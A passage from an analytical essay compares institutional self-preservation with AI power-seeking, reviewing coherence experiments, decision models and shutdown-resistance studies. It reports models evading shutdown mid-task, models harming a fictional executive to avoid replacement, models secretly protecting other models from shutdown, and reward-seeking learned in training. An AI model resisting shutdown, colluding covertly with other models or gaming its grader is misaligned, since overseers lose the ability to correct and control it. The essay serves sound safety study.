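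The choice of well-known organizations may also have created part of the pattern. Suppose that half of all organizations are intelligent, half are coherent, and the two traits are unrelated. Out of 100 organizations, 25 would have both traits, 50 would have only one, and 25 would have neither. If an organization needs at least one of the traits to become well known, participants would think of only the 75 that do. All of the unintelligent organizations in that group would be coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones would be. Intelligence and coherence would then seem to conflict even though neither affects the other.

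A less coherent entity isn't necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the share that it uses coherently. An entity with a capability of 100 that uses only 30 percent of it coherently would have an effective capability of 30, compared with 9 for an entity with a capability of 10 that uses 90 percent coherently. Governments, for example, often work against themselves but can still start wars.

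### The "hot mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence in AI models directly. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and examined how the mistakes varied. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its error comes from bias. If its results vary, some of the error comes from variance. Their main measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

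error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The table applies a squared-error version of this measure, one of several they used, to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A nine times in ten, B otherwise | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

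The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all available by summer 2025. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software repair, and the longer attempts were more incoherent even though their success rates were similar. The fact that harder tasks need more reasoning could therefore explain only part of the pattern.

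The results for larger models were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as these models grew, but bias fell faster. The models seemed to learn the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

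Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They still worry about AI systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal they were trained on. Their experiments didn't test this case.

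The measure is a poor guide to whether a model has a dangerous goal. In the last row of the table, every mistake is the same, but the model still scores 90 percent because it rarely makes that mistake. If answer B were an attempt to disable a safety monitor, most people wouldn't find the high score reassuring. A very capable model could have tiny errors, nearly all from variance, and still pursue its goals very effectively. A good poker player would also seem incoherent, because the best strategy includes random bluffing.

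Most of the errors in these experiments were also failures of ability. A model that gives five different answers to a chemistry question probably doesn't know the answer, and that is weak evidence of what it would do with knowledge and power. The safety questions are more relevant to instrumental convergence. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, its answer changed almost every time. However, they chose that example because it was one of the most variable. Answering a question about shutdown is also different from facing shutdown, which other experiments have tested.

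Still, the experiments are evidence against the assumption that AI systems automatically become single-minded as they improve. Grace's critics can't yet use coherence to explain why AI would be more dangerous than a corporation. They have better evidence that AI systems differ from corporations in speed and ease of copying, and that they could become much more capable.

Developers may be able to make AI systems more consistent by combining several judgments, as institutions do when a hospital asks for a second opinion or an appeals court uses several judges. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the last row of the table, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and the error incoherence from 90 to 50 percent. Averaging is harder when an action can't be undone,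 because a system running a power plant, for example, can't make nine attempts and average the results. But a team of AI agents could compare plans before acting, and so might be much more coherent than any one of its members.

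## What the institutional record implies for predictions about AI

The average behavior of institutions would be a poor forecast for AI, because AI systems differ from institutions in how fast they act, how easily they can be copied and how much they depend on people. It is more useful to ask which conditions made institutions resist or give way, and whether a particular AI system meets them. Six conditions came up repeatedly: whether the institution could complete its goal, whether the people in charge had other values, whether a principal could close it, what it had to give up for extra resources, whether it had the means to resist, and which traits selection favored.

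### The chance of success

Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument for AI catastrophe, as Thorstad presents it, has six premises. By 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, and people will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. This power-seeking will grow until humanity is fully disempowered, which will be an existential catastrophe. Institutions provide evidence mainly about the fourth premise, that some misaligned agents will seek power.

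In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith examines that premise more closely and points out that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and by many different paths. If that assumption is false, an AI has to weigh the gains from a takeover against the risk of failing and against what it could get by cooperating.

Suppose we rate the best possible outcome for an agent at 1 and the worst at 0. Cooperating is worth *V*, a successful bid for power is worth *W*, a failed one is worth *F*, and the chance of success is *q*. The bid is worthwhile when:

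*qW* + (1 − *q*)*F* > *V*

If success gives the agent everything it wants and failure is the worst thing that could happen to it, this reduces to *q* > *V*. Somebody who knows nothing about the agent's goals might consider every value of *V* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability that a bid is worthwhile then equals the agent's chance of success, *q*, whether that is 1 percent or 95 percent.

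This helps explain why Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more for agents close to absolute power. He also proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options. For example, if one option lets an agent choose later between painting and music, and another between farming and fishing, neither gives it more power than the other. An option that lets it bring about any outcome doesn't have this problem, because it includes everything the others offer.

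The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more skeptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that even if an agent's desires are random, rationality favors only choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or keep more options open for later. He finds no general bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, such as survival and resources.

The biases he does find can be small. Suppose an agent has three options and values each possible outcome at random between 0 and 1. One option leads to a known outcome, and each of the other two is a coin toss between two outcomes. The known outcome is the best choice about 38 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent without bias, because averaging two outcomes pulls the value of each coin toss toward the middle. Shutdown is often more predictable than carrying on, so this bias could even favor shutdown.

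Gallow and Tarsney assume random goals, but developers know something about the systems they train, much as legislators do about the agencies they set up. If training makes an AI content with its situation, *V* is high, and a bid for power may not be worthwhile even with a good chance of success. If training makes the AI care about the people it would disempower, *W* is low.

Some of these protections are weaker if, as assumed, an AI has many routes to power. Suppose its scruples have a 90 percent chance of ruling out any given route. The chance that they leave at least one open is 10 percent with a single route, but 88 percent with 20 independent routes. An objection to having power over people at all would rule out every route at once, so it would protect people much better than a list of forbidden methods. The senior British civil servants who thought ministers should decide the future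 of their departments had this broader kind of objection.

For a company like Walmart, *q* is practically zero, so its restraint is no evidence about what it wants. But institutions have often turned down smaller kinds of power that were well within reach. Atlantic Philanthropies could have lasted forever, AA could have banked the bequest, and South Africa could have kept its nuclear weapons. Poor odds don't explain their restraint, so it is evidence about their goals and values. It counts against the idea that any competent agent will take whatever power it can get, but it can't show that an AI will have similar goals and values, because people acquired theirs in a very different way.

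### Which conditions AI systems meet

Most of the work that people give AI systems today can be finished, such as fixing a bug or writing a report. Institutions with a task they could finish, such as Freedom to Marry, sometimes closed without resisting. An AI assistant with a single job should likewise have little reason to resist shutdown once the job is done, though it may have a reason to resist before then. A standing assignment, such as running a company profitably, is never done. Developers could put time limits on such assignments, as legislators do with sunset clauses, but customers may not want to buy an agent that stops working on a set date.

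Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest making shutdown an AI's final goal. An AI that became able to escape its test environment, for example, would use that ability to turn itself off, and its developers would learn of the danger without suffering the consequences. One objection is that such an AI has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, as Thornley's theorem implies for any agent that prefers shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem isn't so serious, but an AI that threatened people until they switched it off could do real damage first, whereas a commission eager to disband might only hand in a hasty report.

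Competing values are harder to predict. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, since even one that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But a catastrophe would require an AI to care far too little about human disempowerment, or to care so much about something else that it outweighed the AI's concern about disempowerment.

AI systems have learned unintended goals. One agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems and that language models understand much more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would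 infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer shows that the model understood the moral problem, but it is much weaker evidence of what a similar system would do with real power. In Perrow's terms, it is closer to an official goal than an operative one. Developers can look for the operative goal as an observer of an institution would, by studying decisions where survival isn't at stake, and they can study many more of them. But an AI that knows its developers are watching may behave better than it otherwise would, as a hospital might on the day of an inspection.

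Developers can usually shut down a model on their own servers far more easily than Congress can close an agency. They lose this advantage when they publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then download and run a copy, and no single principal can shut down every copy. Even a model on one company's servers takes instructions from several people, and it may have to work out which of them is entitled to stop it. The leaders of the United States Institute of Peace based their whole legal case on a similar question.

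The disadvantages of growth that held back many institutions may not apply to AI. Unlike a plumber who hires twenty employees, an AI agent that rents a second server doesn't lose its independence. It still needs somebody to pay for the server, and a sudden demand for computing power may attract attention, but growth interferes less with its goals. The reluctance of many firms and officials to expand is therefore some of the institutional evidence least applicable to AI.

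AI systems also have less capacity to resist than many institutions do, at least for now. If a model had little power to resist shutdown, its compliance is weak evidence that it had no motive to resist. The same is true of the International Refugee Organization's quiet closure. The best evidence comes from experiments that give a model an opportunity to resist and record whether it does.

### What happens when researchers try to shut models down

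Thorstad describes one of the most thorough of these experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

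An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

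Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence of danger. It was one study of one task in which nobody could be harmed, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model. The researchers had also told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Still, the most capable models resisted often, which fits the idea that an agent needs some intelligence to see why survival is useful. With only thirteen models, though, the pattern could also reflect differences in how developers trained them.

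Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two Google DeepMind researchers, tried to find the cause. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each version of the instructions.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accepted shutdown immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model should comply | 84% |
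| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown until the task was finished | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7 percent of runs, but it didn't necessarily fight shutdown in the other 93 percent, because the researchers counted any other action as noncompliance, including an attempt to hand in its answers early. In a third of the noncompliant runs, Gemini considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and the player assumes that the announcement is another clue.

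With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 runs each. The wording mattered a good deal, since Schlatter and colleagues' own clarified instructions worked less well even in the DeepMind setup. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and the result applies only to that task and wording.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behavior better than an innate drive to survive. In the comments on their post, one of them distinguishes "narrow" convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because that would interrupt its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself that it learned in training. The experiment shows at most the narrow kind. A critic replies that the narrow kind is enough for the convergence argument, because a model that works out in each task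 that survival is useful will behave much like one that always values survival.

The critic describes the argument correctly. Models that resist shutdown during a task and accept it afterwards behave much like the mine inspectorate's director, who fought closure only for the sake of the inspections. But the experiment shows that most of these models also valued obedience to instructions, which could outweigh finishing the task. The experiment supports Goal Realization and suggests that a sentence in a model's instructions can determine whether it meets Goal Pursuit.

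The two sides disagree mainly about whether such sentences will keep working. If developers can tell a model in plain language that human control always comes first, and trust it to obey in situations nobody foresaw, many problems become easier. The critic expects longer training on difficult tasks to make models better at spotting useful but unwelcome actions, and doubts that developers can list all those actions in advance.

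The models' behavior in a 2025 Anthropic experiment is harder to attribute to an interrupted task. According to a passage quoted by a commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that a replacement with exactly the same goals was about to take over. Most of the models still took harmful action against the fictional executive responsible for the replacement.

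This resembles the merger that keeps the mine inspections but dismisses the inspectors. A model pursuing only the company's goals should have accepted the replacement. Some outputs expressed doubt that the replacement had the same goals, a reason a loyal director might also give. Others stated that self-preservation was critical without first raising that doubt. Anthropic suspected a mixture of motives, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup, so the result doesn't establish a will to survive, but it doesn't fit the purely instrumental explanation either.

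### Results from 2026

Newer tests have found much lower rates of resistance in ordinary work. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) inserts shutdown requests into records of AI agents' work. The seven models tested had explicit shutdown instructions and could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of software tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent in 50 replayed sessions with real users.

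Most of the noncompliance came from the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. In the replayed sessions, Qwen's noncompliance rate was 6.1 percent and the other four models had no failures. The signature check was a good addition, because a model that ignores a forged request is protecting its principal's authority. But some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't comply. On the software tasks, most noncompliant models never openly refused, so a developer who looked only for refusals would have missed them.

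These results count clearly against the prediction by the more-than-half standard used for institutions. But even these rates would be a practical problem, because a company that interrupted 10,000 agents a day would have 80 failures at the lowest rate and 360 at the highest. The figures can't show that models have become more obedient since Schlatter and colleagues' study, because the tasks, instructions and definitions of resistance all differ.

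Other experiments from 2026 found more resistance, but in a form that the convergence argument doesn't predict. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on work led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. Her team asked seven models to carry out tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done faithfully. All seven sometimes protected the other model without being asked. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7 percent of one set of trials, in which it had a record of working well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, while the others usually acted in secret.

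Protecting the other model didn't help finish the assigned task. It looks more like loyalty between colleagues. Song's team doesn't know the cause, but suggests that the models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from their training data, overgeneralizing lessons about avoiding harm, or acting on a real motive to preserve other models.

Gemini 3 Pro also acted to prevent its own shutdown more often when it had information about another model, in 31 percent of trials compared with 1 percent. Kahn describes a March 2026 Google DeepMind study in which scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when researchers removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. That is good news for most businesses, whose instructions almost never contain such language. But Song's instructions didn't contain it either, so removing it isn't a complete solution.

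### Training as selection

Training an AI is also a form of selection, but it favors behavior that earns reward, whereas selection among institutions directly favors survival. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior in its successful attempts more likely. Resistance to shutdown will become more common only if attempts that include it tend to earn more reward.

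Suppose that a share *p* of a model's attempts have some trait, such as carrying on when somebody interrupts. Attempts with the trait succeed at a rate *a*, and the others succeed at a rate *b*. If each round of training makes behavior more common in proportion to its success, then:

change in the trait's share = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / average success rate

This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If 20 percent of attempts have the trait and succeed 60 percent of the time, while the others succeed 40 percent of the time, the trait's share rises to 27 percent after one round and 94 percent after ten. If no attempt has the trait, *p* is zero and stays zero, however useful the trait would be.

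*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation first on a small artificial system and then on small language models. In the artificial system, the researchers kept the reward rule fixed and varied how closely a trait correlated with good performance. Traits became more common when they correlated with reward and rarer when they correlated with poor performance. So an AI can acquire a tendency that its developers never meant to reward, much as the mine inspectorate that survived in the earlier example did so because of a levy that nobody had designed to preserve it.

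Developers also have more control over the terms of the equation than legislatures do, because a developer decides what earns reward, while a government has little control over which agencies outlast their opponents. If shutdown interrupts training tasks and only finished tasks earn reward, then *a* is larger than *b* and the tendency to carry on will spread. If the developer rewards stopping when asked, the sign reverses. OpenAI has found that a small amount of training in beneficial traits made a model more truthful, transparent and open to correction, including on tasks outside that training.

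Developers can still select for the wrong trait without noticing. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with computing power held constant, will favor strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward. If a model trains for 10,000 rounds on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in about 100 rounds, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, where reward-seeking wins out if training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

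The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of o3 from different stages of training that their grader favored one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. The results may differ because of the models' training or the details of the test.

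A model that seeks reward doesn't necessarily seek survival. It resembles Merton's rule-bound officials, or a loan officer who pursues a repayment target. If its grader rewards accepting shutdown, the model has a reason to accept it, at least while it expects to be graded. Varied training therefore gives some reason to worry about unintended goals, but it doesn't by itself lead to the self-preservation that the convergence argument predicts.

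Selection continues after training, because customers keep some AI systems and abandon others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this with a "lineage", meaning all the copies of one model or its successive versions. In each round, every copy faces the same demand, and only the copies that meet it survive. Suppose that somebody interrupts a task in every round. There is a 90 percent chance that people want the agent to finish and a 10 percent chance that they want it to stop, and the agent can't tell which. A lineage whose copies always finish has a 12 percent chance of lasting 20 rounds (0.9^20).

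If a share *f* of the copies finish and people want them to with probability *p*, the lineage's long-run growth depends on:

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*, so the most successful lineage is one where 90 percent of copies finish and 10 percent stop. Real customers rarely abandon every copy at once, and a model that could distinguish the two situations would do even better. But the example shows how a model could keep ignoring some requests to stop because customers often reward persistence, even if none of its copies wants to survive.
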